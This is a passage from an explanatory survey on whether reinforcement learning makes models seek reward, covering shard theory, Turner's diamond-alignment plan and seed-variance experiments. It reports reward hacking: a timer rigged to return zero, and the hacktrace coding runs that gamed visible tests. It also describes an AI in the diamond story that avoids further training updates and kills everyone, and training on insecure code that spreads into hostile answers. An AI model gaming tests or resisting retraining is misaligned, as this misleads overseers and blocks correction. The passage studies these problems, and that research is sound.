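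These conditions are stricter than the 2022 definition. A model that always chose a high score over a finished task but never interfered with the scoring would be a reward optimiser under that definition, but it would not count against the first prediction. Turner acknowledges that reward optimisation without tampering is possible and that there are no experimental data on it, so the low rate of tampering supports only part of the third claim.

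The line between gaming and tampering can also be hard to draw. One commenter on the follow-up recalled a model that had to make a program run as fast as possible and changed the timer to always return zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so changing it is not tampering with the function. Other readers doubted that the difference mattered much in practice, since a model that will do anything to make its work look good to a grader can be dangerous even if the grader's score is not its goal. The difference does matter for prevention, because protecting the reward program stops an agent from overwriting it, but only better grading stops an agent from exploiting a flawed test.

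### What experiments have to separate

Argument can show that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, and that a tie in training leaves the goal undetermined. The two-lever example refutes the claim that model-free training can never produce a policy that follows reward. But for a particular language model, the answer depends on facts that no one can work out in advance: how much influence the idea of reward had before reinforcement learning began, how often the graders rewarded behaviour nobody wanted, and which of the equally general concepts the network used.

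Experimenters can vary the first two directly, by giving the same reward to different starting networks or by planting known mistakes in the grading. To test the third, they have to give the model a choice it did not face in training, between getting reward and doing the task. The model must also believe the reward is available, because if it thinks a reward button is disconnected, ignoring the button doesn't show whether reward is its goal.

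Even a model that clearly prefers reward could do so for different reasons. According to Turner, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" while reasoning might value reward, might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, might be repeating a pattern from its training text, or might need reward for some other purpose. Changing the model's circumstances can distinguish some of these explanations. A model that wants reward only to protect its other goals should lose interest in it once it believes it won't be trained further, whereas a model that values reward for its own sake should still take it.

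## Shard theory: learned values as context-dependent influences

Shard theory tries to explain how rewards turn into goals, first in people and then in trained networks. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, building on Turner's claim that reward strengthens what a learner is already doing and need not become its goal. In a 2023 interview with Pope, the host of AXRP described it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In his overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell explains that the theory starts with people because they are the only existing generally intelligent agents that learn by reinforcement.

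### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

- Most of its circuits start with roughly random local wiring and learn from experience what to do. Genes do not specify them in detail.
- It learns by self-supervision, which means that it keeps predicting what it will sense next and corrects its mistakes. In this way it builds a world model, an internal picture of what things exist and how they behave.
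- It learns by reinforcement. Hard-wired circuits detect a few simple events, such as sugar on the tongue, and send out a reward that makes the brain's recent activity more likely in similar circumstances.

The main example is an infant with a pouch of juice. At first the infant doesn't know what juice is. It reaches out, grabs the pouch and happens to get some juice into its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the tendency to reach when a pouch is in view. At this stage the infant has only acquired a reflex.

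A model with one weight shows how such a reflex comes to depend on what the infant sees. The logit for reaching out is the weight multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the scene looks like a juice pouch. The weight starts at 0, so the infant reaches half the time whatever it sees. After two rewarded grabs at a learning rate of 1, the weight is 0.88 and the infant reaches for a pouch 71% of the time. It reaches for something that looks half like a pouch 61% of the time, and for something that looks nothing like one still 50% of the time.

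Meanwhile, the infant's world model improves, and the infant learns that a pouch still exists when out of sight. This concept of a pouch is now active when the infant is rewarded, so the concept comes to trigger the learned tendency, as the sight of a pouch already does. The infant begins to turn round for a pouch it remembers leaving behind. Later, it can imagine several courses of action, and the same tendency leads it to favour those that end with juice.

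A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. The context is whatever the agent is perceiving and thinking at the time. A bid is anything a shard does that makes the agent's planning more likely to settle on an outcome the shard favours. For example, the juice-shard might bring back a memory of drinking juice as the infant is deciding where to crawl. A shard can do this without needing to plan, because it repeats ways of influencing the planner that led to juice before. There is no reason to expect it to use untried methods.

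As with the pizza in Turner's essay, the resulting value concerns juice because the infant was thinking of juice when it acted and had no concept of its reward circuitry. Suppose that as an adult it learns some neuroscience and considers stimulating the circuit with an electrode. The adult does not expect this plan to lead to juice, so the juice-shard makes the adult no more likely to choose it. The theory allows for some shards that favour particular sensations, or even reward, but predicts that most will favour things in the world.

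Pope and Turner also give an example of something the theory rules out. They imagine a report that people become timid among tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. Shard theory could explain this only if sunflowers activated an influence that reward had strengthened in similar surroundings. Hardly anyone has a history that would produce such an influence, so the theory counts against the report.

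The example works because we know roughly what experiences people have had with sunflowers. With behaviour around parents, food or money, we can much more easily think of a past reward that would explain whatever people do. When asked how to test the theory, its defenders conceded that experiments are difficult because shards depend sensitively on each person's history. They suggested testing the theory's assumptions about the brain.

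### How to find shards and combine their bids

Lawrence Chan summarised shard theory in nine theses in December 2022. The central thesis is that an agent consists of many context-dependent influences. For example, an infant may crawl towards an interesting adult, then see a bottle and change direction. This looks like a mistake if we assume the infant ranks all outcomes and pursues the best, but it is expected under shard theory.

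Shards also differ from the subagents of some other theories, which are small agents with their own goals, because a shard can be as simple as a reflex. Kaj Sotala replied that his own model of subagents already included competing bids, a selection process that learns from past rewards, and "habitual" subagents that carry out routines without planning. Chan agreed that the two models were close. Another reader saw support for shard theory in the lamprey, a parasitic fish whose brain has a similar arrangement. Separate regions bid for actions such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum gives the strongest bid control of the muscles. A critic thought that most of the theory's true claims had already appeared elsewhere under other names.

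Chan's main complaint was that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a network. Even a sympathetic reader wanted to know how many neurons make up a shard, and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another during training. Without answers, the number of shards depends partly on how a researcher chooses to describe the network's behaviour. If a robot fetches cups in the kitchen and books in the study, one researcher could count two shards, and another could count a single shard for fetching what belongs in the room.

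The theory also leaves open how bids combine, which affects its predictions. Suppose the infant's juice-shard bids 5 for crawling straight to the juice, and its toy-shard bids 4 for staying with a toy. Each bids 3 for a slower plan, dragging the toy along to the juice. If the planner adds up the bids, the slower plan wins with 6. If the strongest single bid wins, as in the lamprey, the infant abandons the toy. So even a complete list of an agent's shards wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap here and said he was working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan.

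### Which shards gain control

Chan calls a shard agentic if it strategically pursues a goal in many contexts. According to the theory, agentic shards gradually take control. For instance, a person's health-shard may lead them to take a route home that avoids the sweet shop. The craving for sweets then never becomes active, so no reward strengthens it, while the health-shard continues to be reinforced.

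Chan gives a simple model in which each shard has a logit, and the agent follows each shard with a probability given by the softmax of the logits. If the health-shard's logit is 2 and the craving's is 1, the agent follows the craving 27% of the time. If the health-shard's logit rises to 5 while the craving's stays at 1, this falls to 1.8%, and at 8 it is below 0.1%. Weight decay or similar pressure could speed up the craving's decline by shrinking parameters that the agent no longer uses. But the model assumes that following the health-shard keeps leading to reward, which would not happen if the shard avoided every temptation but failed at the agent's tasks.

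Chan expects agents to become more coherent with training but is unsure whether one shard prevails over the others or they merge. One critic complained that defenders of shard theory were so keen to reject the picture of a rational agent maximising a utility function that they neglected the most interesting question, how such an agent could emerge from shards. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average number. Turner expects many agents made of shards to end up maximising a utility function. He considers this a fairly mild claim because the agent would build the function from what it already cared about.

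This concession narrows the disagreement, because an agent that has merged its shards into a utility function may be just as single-minded as the agents in the account that shard theory was meant to replace. Shard theory still makes a distinctive claim about where that function comes from, and therefore about what it contains.

### Whether training can shape the final values

According to shard theory, an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences in training and what it did in response. The Q-learner that forever repeats its first rewarded route through the maze is an extreme case. Chan accepts some such dependence, but expects pretraining and imitating people to prevent many failures of exploration. He also expects training on many tasks to remove odd values that reduce reward, unless the agent deliberately hides them.

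A commenter on one of Turner's essays suggested that path dependence should fade as networks grow, because very wide networks train in something like the lazy regime, where the order of the examples matters little. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore path dependence. The argument is also weaker for reinforcement learning, where even a linear policy can settle early on one action and stop trying the others.

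Some defenders go further and say that architecture matters little, so two different kinds of large network with the same training would reach similar values. In a footnote, Turner cites experiments in which networks with different architectures learned to classify the same images in roughly the same order. Chan doubts the claim because of research on small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. These networks represented the numbers as waves, but a one-layer transformer used between three and five main frequencies, while a simpler network of comparable size used up to fifty. Networks can learn examples in the same order but compute the answers differently, and the computation determines how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

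The most ambitious thesis is that developers can learn to choose a sequence of situations and rewards that reliably produces the values they want. Chan agrees that such a sequence exists in principle but thinks it would be hard to find, partly because even small networks trained on identical data can differ when their random seeds differ. Another critic observed that any such plan involves many choices that nobody yet knows how to make. The plan's defenders may reply that most choices would work because value formation is robust, but the critic asked how they could have learned this.

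If developers had this kind of control, goal misgeneralisation would no longer be a separate problem. A reward for reaching doors might produce an agent that wants red things, but that would be fine if red things were what the developers wanted. Similarly, a flawed reward might reliably lead to good values. Chan sympathises with judging training by its final result, but still sees a use for working separately on what to reward and whether the agent comes to pursue it. For example, a team can test a method of grading answers long before anyone can predict what values the grades will produce.

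### The evidence from human genetics

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory treats the human mind too much as a blank slate. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, that found an average heritability of 49%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. The heritability of political values is about 40%. Growing up in the same household usually made little difference. The heritability of intelligence rises with age, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller finds this rise hard to reconcile with the idea that genes only set up a few simple rewards at birth.

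Pope and Turner replied that their theory is about how genes influence values, not how much. They had argued that the genome cannot wire a fear of death directly to the concept of death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in an unpredictable place. Miller answered that by this reasoning genes couldn't build a spine either. But a spine grows in a predictable place without being learned, so the comparison doesn't refute Pope and Turner's argument.

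Skill in mathematics is also heritable, although evolution surely did not wire algebra into the brain. Genes might affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how they are initially connected. Similarly, a gene that made sweet tastes more rewarding would produce heritable differences in how much adults like juice, without containing any information about juice. Heritability alone therefore can't show whether a value is innate or learned.

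The weak effect of the shared household is harder for shard theory to explain. Children in one family meet many of the same rewards, so if rewards strongly shape values, we would expect the children to become more alike. Pope and Turner's emphasis on the path of learning suggests a possible explanation, because siblings can respond differently to the same home and so end up with different histories. But this explanation also makes the theory harder to test.

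Steven Byrnes's model of the brain separates a learning system from a hard-wired steering system. He thinks the facial expression of disgust is innate, but that people learn the concept of disgust and the thoughts that set off the reaction. Chan had presented Byrnes's model as a rival to shard theory, but Byrnes largely agrees that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are hard-wired.

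*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits processes such as conditioning. It also finds that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learned values less local than the juice example suggests. For instance, a parent's warning that sweet drinks rot teeth may change a child's attitude to drinks the child has never tasted.

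Errors in the theory's account of people weaken its main source of support, because Pope and Turner use people as the example of how reinforcement produces values. These errors do not necessarily apply to networks, which have no genes and often start from random parameters.

### A plan to train an agent to want diamonds

Turner applied the theory to an artificial agent in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a detailed story about training an AI to make a lot of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much easier to describe. The AI kills everyone in the story, but this doesn't count as a failure because the aim is only to see whether training could give an agent a chosen goal that it keeps as it becomes more capable.

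The plan begins with a large network pretrained on text, images and other data in which diamonds often appear. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them. It therefore has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. Policy gradient training then rewards the robot for approaching diamonds.

At first the reward could strengthen an interest in shiny things just as easily as an interest in diamonds. So the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, some chairs or a white shiny object, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner puts this step early because the robot doesn't yet understand that it is in training, so it can't behave well just to protect some other goal. Tasks then become harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving mazes, and each ends with a diamond and a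 reward. Other shards also form, but Turner expects the diamond-shard to become the strongest because diamonds are present at every reward.

The trainers also have the robot choose between two guaranteed diamonds and a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average. They give a negative reward for taking the guaranteed diamonds and a positive one for taking the gamble. This favours the parts of the diamond-shard that aim for more diamonds over those for which a few are enough.

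Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to foresee that further updates might weaken its interest in diamonds. Predicting that this would lead to fewer diamonds, it avoids such updates or returns to an earlier copy of itself. It then reconciles its shards in what Turner calls a values handshake. Suppose a shard for looking at diamonds draws the AI towards some nearby, and it misses a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring those first and looking afterwards would have led to more of both acquiring and looking. The AI changes itself to remove such conflicts, and ends up with a single utility function that gives diamonds a large weight.

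One commenter worried that if the trainers sometimes misjudge an object, an agent that has learned to predict their judgements will earn more reward than one that wants diamonds. Turner didn't think the labels had to be perfect. He imagined between 50 and 1,000 judgements early in training, and expected a few errors to produce only weak additional shards. His answer fits a network that doesn't yet have a concept of its trainers' judgements. As with the robot that had a weight on expected reward, the answer changes if pretraining has already supplied that concept.

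Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training on diamonds alone would produce a robot that doesn't think much. Training it on tasks that require thinking would reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and the robot would come to value those too. Even its interest in diamonds might split into interests in glitter, cut stones or being close to a gem.

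Turner replied that the chess games and mazes do require thinking. He expected the other shards to form, but asked why an interest in diamonds would not form alongside them. He agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly and called this one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail, but thought that fairly simple changes to training might fix it.

Soares's deeper objection was that there is no reason to expect an AI reflecting on its many shards to settle on valuing diamonds. People can resolve conflicts among their own values in different ways. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet some could drop a bomb that killed as many. A person who reflects on this might conclude that distant people matter as much as nearby ones, or that nearby people matter as little as distant ones. The stronger feeling does not always win, either. Someone may greatly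 enjoy mocking a rival group and still give it up because of faint unease.

Turner answered that an AI mainly motivated by diamonds would reject any new utility function that it expected to produce no diamonds. He also distinguished between two kinds of conflict between shards. A shard for making diamonds and one for making staples compete for energy, but they can divide the available resources. A shard for mocking rivals and one for kindness push the AI towards opposite behaviour, so the weaker may disappear. This answer is reasonable if the diamond-shard is strong when the AI chooses, but it doesn't show that the shard will be. A shard that is strong in mazes may not be strong when the AI thinks abstractly about its own values.

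Other readers tried to fill this gap. One predicted that the shards most involved in planning would determine the outcome, so an interest in science or power might have more influence than a liking for diamonds. Such an AI would plan around its other urges, as people plan around a craving for ice cream. Another reader proposed rewarding the AI for concluding "more diamonds" when it reflects. By that stage, though, an AI that understood its training could give the rewarded answer regardless of what it wanted.

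Readers also argued about whether the example of humans supports the plan. People have separate drives for things like sex and looking after children, and one reader pointed out that they keep having children as they become more capable. Another replied that the number of children tends to fall as education and income rise, because contraception and other inventions let people satisfy these drives without reproducing. If each generation had too few children to replace itself, there would eventually be no descendants. The first reader thought this was still far from MIRI's prediction that an AI trained to care about people would almost certainly end up not caring about them at all.

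Soares and Turner also disagreed about what would count as success. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares explains that MIRI posed the diamond problem to find out how to make an AI cleanly pursue one particular objective, and that researchers would learn little about this from training that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some contexts. Turner thinks a pure diamond maximiser is an unnatural thing to aim for, and that a training recipe can be useful before anyone understands what it produces. He points out that people who recommend deep learning for recognising images can't say which visual features the network will use.

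Turner later said that the theoretical work had stalled because he got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material. Some readers told him that everybody already knew this material, but they didn't seem to him to understand it, and he felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across. More theory also seemed less important until he had confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent shards, so he turned to experiments, including one on a maze-solving network. None of the open questions about shards had been answered when he stopped. He still considered the theory better than describing a network as a bag of shallow heuristics, because it was an attempt to explain how intelligence could grow out of many interlocking parts.

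### Rival descriptions of the same agent

The same training could also have produced an agent that another theory describes better, such as a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's behaviour may vary between contexts, but only because different actions serve its internal objective in each.

Another possibility is that the agent's choices fit a single utility function, whatever computation produces them. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that large language models increasingly behave this way. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

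probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. They found that such functions fitted larger models better, and that these models chose between gambles roughly according to the average utility of the possible results. They also reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others.

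Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. When the model could also answer that the lives were equally valuable, it mostly did. The order of the options can matter too. A model that always picks the first option will seem exactly indifferent once researchers average over both orders, even though its choices don't depend on the outcomes. So a good fit can show that a model answers one form of question consistently without showing that it would act on the same preferences elsewhere.

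Almost any behaviour fits some utility function if the outcomes are described finely enough. An infant who prefers juice to toys in the kitchen and toys to juice in the playroom has no consistent ranking of juice and toys, but does have a consistent ranking of "juice in the kitchen", "toys in the kitchen" and so on. The claim that an agent has a utility function therefore rules out shard-like behaviour only if its advocates say in advance which differences between situations to ignore.

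The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic set out in 2026, is a more recent view that applies especially to language models. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers and fictional characters. On this view, later training mainly selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, so one can predict what the model will do by asking what the assistant would do. The three researchers leave open how much of a model's behaviour this explains, and whether the network has any goals apart from the assistant's.

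The table compares what these descriptions would most naturally predict about a language model trained to repair programs and answer customers' questions. Suppose the model can make a faulty program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code.

| Description | The same choice, worded like a coding task or like a customer's question | Developers reward hard-coded answers, in coding tasks only |
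|---|---|---|
| Shards | The choice shifts towards whatever earned reward in the setting it resembles | More hard-coding in similar tasks, little change elsewhere |
| One internal objective | The choice stays the same unless the wording changes the expected consequences | Depends on whether the objective changes or only the means of reaching it |
| Utility function | The choice stays the same | The trade-off between honesty and passing tests shifts wherever it arises |
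| Selected character | The choice stays the same unless the wording calls up another character | Dishonesty spreads to unrelated tasks if hard-coding suggests a dishonest character |

Betley and colleagues reported a spread of this kind in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked similar effects to a pattern of internal activity that was also strong on text spoken by morally dubious characters. Both results fit better with the idea that training selected a character than with the idea that it taught a collection of narrow coding habits.

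Shard theory could accommodate them by saying that the training strengthened a shard that favours harm in general and is active in almost every context. But if the same training could produce either a narrow or a broad shard, the theory predicts neither result until someone can say how broad the new shard will be. The character view has a similar weakness, because someone must first say which character a rewarded act suggests. Code with hidden flaws might suggest a malicious programmer or a careless one, and the two would answer a medical question quite differently.

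## Experiments that change only the seed, the initialisation or the hyperparameters

Shard theory predicts that an agent's values depend on the path its training took. Researchers can test how much the path matters by training the same network many times on the same data and objective, changing one choice between runs. They may change a hyperparameter, the scale of the starting weights, or only the seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The seed normally determines both the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

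Experimenters then score each run on new examples from the training distribution and on examples unlike those in training. If the runs score differently on the first set, the change affected how well training optimised the objective. If they score alike on the first set but differently on the second, the objective did not fully determine what the network learned, and the change influenced it. If they score alike on both, the change had little effect, and any mistakes come from something the runs share, such as the data or the architecture.

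A handful of runs can miss an unusual outcome. If one run in ten learns something different, two runs have only a 19% chance of including such a run, and a 95% chance takes 29 runs. Few developers can afford to train a large language model more than once, so most of the evidence comes from small networks or from brief further training of large ones.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 networks from the same copy of BERT, an early pretrained language model. Each time, they added a small classifier with random weights and trained the whole network on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples.

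On new MNLI pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic test on which shortcuts give wrong answers. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the sentences share their words will conclude that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. All 100 networks still accepted at least 93% of the valid inferences between sentences with overlapping words, so the better networks hadn't simply learned to reject every pair.

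Even the best network did only modestly better than guessing, which would score 50%. All the networks failed on some other constructions, and none got more than 4% right when the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers". The seed therefore affected how much a network relied on word overlap in some kinds of sentence. In others, every run made the same mistake because of the shared pretrained weights or the MNLI examples.

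McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many equally good local minima. Juneja and colleagues later found support for this, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The networks that used sentence structure and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

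D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that the problem extended well beyond one language test. Their example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The difference is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, or if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Gradient descent fits the early data equally well in both cases, and the starting guess for D determines which forecast it produces.

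To look for the same effect in large networks, they pretrained a bigger version of BERT five times and trained each copy on MNLI with 20 seeds. The 100 scores on new MNLI pairs of the same genres ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS varied with the seeds used for pretraining and for MNLI training. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so choosing the network with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped on HANS. The result confirmed McCoy and colleagues' expectation that pretraining would add to the variation.

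Changing the seed affected image classifiers more on some tests outside the training distribution than on others. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions also varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but chance could explain most of this.

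Small differences between runs on a benchmark may also be partly due to which test examples it contains. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated variation in true error was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. The seed therefore made little difference to how well the smaller model learned the task, but it did affect the larger one.

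The models in these studies are now old, but newer experiments have found the same division in networks trained from scratch. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to turn statements into questions. Every training question fitted both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules differ on a sentence such as "The horse that can jump will eat", where only the second gives "Will the horse that can jump eat?"

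Each design was trained with 80 seeds. Most six-layer networks applied the correct rule to nearly every new sentence, but some that differed only in their seed applied the wrong rule just as consistently. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule reliably. Adding sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule made that rule more common but did not eliminate the wrong one.

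### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues described networks that learned to generalise long after fitting their training data, an effect the researchers called grokking. A network saw half the entries of a table for an operation such as division modulo 97 and had to predict the other half. In one run it got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the rest. Anyone who stopped training when the training score levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

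The two-weight model from supervised training can reproduce this delay. It has one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2), so the correct output for the new input (1, 0) is 1. The table gives the number of steps, at a learning rate of 0.1, until each output is within 0.1 of its correct value. The weight-decay column gives the coefficient of the sum of squared weights in the penalty.

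| Starting weights | Weight decay | Training example | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 5 | never |
| (3, 0) | 0.0005 | 5 | about 32,000 |
| (3, 0) | 0.005 | 5 | about 3,200 |
| (30, 0) | 0.005 | 8 | about 5,500 |

The delay is the time weight decay takes to remove what remains of the starting weights. If the weights start at (0, 0), there is nothing to remove, so the model generalises as soon as it fits the example.

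*Omnigrok* (2022) found the same pattern in networks trained to imitate another network. When the starting weights were twice the usual size, a network without weight decay never generalised, one with weak decay generalised late, and one with strong decay generalised quickly. When they were half the usual size, the network always generalised quickly. Weight decay didn't affect the time to fit the training data, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Lyu and colleagues later proved that generalisation comes later with larger starting weights or weaker decay, as *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports.

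Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the length of the delay for linear models. With weak weight decay, the number of steps grows in proportion to

(1 − β) / (η · λ)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β is the momentum, which controls how much of the previous step carries over into the next. In the table's fourth row, η is 0.1, λ is 0.01 (twice the number in the penalty, because differentiating a square gives a factor of 2), and β is 0. Under the formula, the leftover component would take 1,000 steps to shrink by a factor of about 2.7, or 100 steps with a momentum of 0.9. Kim also measured delays in modular addition that followed the formula, although a network learning modular addition is not linear.

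Weight decay helps in the two-weight model because the true weights are also the smallest ones that fit. If the true weights were (3, 1), which also fit the example, decay would move the model away from them. Other penalties can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, networks penalised for the sum of the absolute values of their weights learned modular addition after a delay, even though their sum of squares rose, which is the quantity ordinary weight decay reduces. Generalisation therefore does not always require weights with a small sum of squares.

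Weight decay isn't always necessary either. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that rounding causes some failures to generalise. Without weight decay, a network that already classifies its training data correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its logits larger. With two classes and ordinary 32-bit numbers, once the correct logit is about 17 higher than the other, the computer rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero and learning stops. In its experiments, networks trained with a modified gradient step and no weight decay grokked sooner than networks trained with the best setting of weight decay. Increasing weight decay shortened the delay before grokking only up to a point, beyond which the network couldn't fit its training data at all.

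*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a solvable model in which weight decay affects the delay before the network generalises and the accuracy it can reach, but does not determine whether grokking happens. In the two-weight model, by contrast, only weight decay moves the network towards a general solution, so removing it prevents generalisation. The effect of a hyperparameter therefore depends on what else is moving the network towards a general solution.

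### Seeds and settings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which actions the policy samples, and so what data it learns from. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same policy gradient method and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average reward curves. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so this shows that comparing five runs with five others can mislead, but not how often it does. The researchers also found that the network's size, its activation function and the scaling of the reward could greatly change the results.

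In 2020, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on simulated robots, varying over 50 choices in the design of the training algorithm. The probabilities that the policy initially gave to each action had a surprisingly large effect on the score. They recommend making the starting weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the policy's actions hardly depend on its observations at the start of training. Like the study by Henderson and colleagues, theirs mainly measured the score that training reached, and didn't test whether policies with equal rewards pursued different goals.

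*hacktrace* (2026) studies specification gaming by language models that write code. It records both a model's score and how the model obtained it, and compares the share of problems on which the model passes the visible tests with the share on which it passes all the tests. In one set of ten reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their seed, seven ended in what the paper calls hacking. These models passed the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but all the tests on only 1.7%. Two other runs collapsed and passed nothing.

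The paper classes the tenth run as honest, but that run passed the visible tests on only 8.3% of problems and never passed all of them. The runs that gamed the tests scored far higher on the visible tests, so this is not a case where different seeds led to honest and dishonest solutions that scored equally well. The tenth run may have been honest only because it did not find out how to game the tests.

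The paper reran the ten seeds with a coefficient, λ, raised from 0 to 10. Seven runs were honest, two hacked and one collapsed. Given the paper's subject, λ is probably the weight of a penalty for detected hacking, in which case raising it also changed the objective. But even with λ fixed at 10, one seed produced a model that passed all the tests on 45% of problems, while another produced a model that passed the visible tests on 92% of problems but all the tests on only 7%.

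### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Pretraining language models has proved much more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of open research models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Across seeds, the models had similar accuracy on standard tests and went through the same phases of learning at about the same times. Probes for grammar and meaning also found similar information inside them. The only two clear outliers were both at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their loss.

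This stability is some evidence against the claim that the path of training matters, at least for broad measures of ability. Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions where each model chose every option equally often, two models with this kappa would give the same answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from questions these small models couldn't answer, so it doesn't necessarily reflect different views or goals.

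Some abilities appeared in only some runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same Pythia models the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and checked whether they predicted another 9. At the smaller sizes, models trained with some seeds learned to continue the repetition and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models learned it with all ten seeds, though at different points in training.

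The ability usually appeared suddenly, when several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) learned to select the right tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took a saved copy of a model from just before it could do the task and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the next saved copy. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network was largely ready and the model had been held back by its attention patterns.

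Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in a pretrained model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to random weights, then trained it with 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that gave valid answers. Above 20%, they all gave valid answers. A model three times as large reliably gave valid answers at 10%.

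The seeds' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, even though their losses on the multiple-choice questions fell into separate groups. Averaging over all the data had hidden a large optimisation error on a small part of it.

More parameters made this ability reliable, but in the question-forming experiment they didn't make all seeds learn the same rule. A likely reason is that learning the answer format lowers the training loss, so training pushes every run towards it. The two rules for forming questions fit the training questions equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the correct one, even in a larger network. If this explanation is right, scale should remove some differences between seeds, but not those that don't affect the training loss.

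### Traits acquired in fine-tuning

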